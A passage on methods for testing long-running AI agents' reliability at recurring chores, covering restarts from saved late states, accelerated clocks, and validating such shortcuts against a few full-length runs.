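Tests can take less running time if they start from a late state. Researchers save everything at some point in a long run, including the context window, the memory files and the state of the world, and then start many copies from there. This is especially useful for measuring recovery. An agent that misses a daily chore 2% of the time will miss it about seven times in a year, so a full year gives researchers at most seven chances to see what it does next. Running a hundred copies for one day each, starting the morning after a miss, gives them a hundred chances in a hundred agent-days. If half of the copies miss the chore again, the calculation at the start of this section gives a 40% chance of surviving the year.

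The saved state may not be typical. If all hundred copies start from the same miss, they show only how the agent recovers from that one situation. Starting ten copies from each of ten different misses would be better. The history should also come from the model being tested, because Menon and colleagues found that some models behave differently when they continue another model's run. A short summary cannot replace the full history either. In *EdgeBench*, agents with continuous experience did better than agents that restarted independently, so something useful evidently builds up during a run.

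A simpler method is to speed up the clock. Vending-Bench lets the agent skip to the next morning, which does little harm if nothing would have happened overnight. Shortening the intervals between chores is riskier. An agent that renews a login weekly might go through several compactions between renewals, but if the login lapses every ten minutes, the last renewal is still in the context window when the next one is due. The agent will then probably look more reliable than it is. It could also look less reliable, if so many chores come due that they crowd each other out.

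A fair fast version of a long test would keep the same amount of other work between two due dates. It would take less calendar time but use just as many tokens, so it would cost about as much. It also couldn't speed up anything outside the simulation, such as customers who learn over several weeks how to get a discount.

A few full-length runs could show whether a substitute works. Suppose tests started from a late state predict a 40% chance of surviving a simulated year, but eight out of ten agents survive the full year. If the prediction were right, eight or more would survive only about 1% of the time, so the researchers would have good reason to distrust the substitute.
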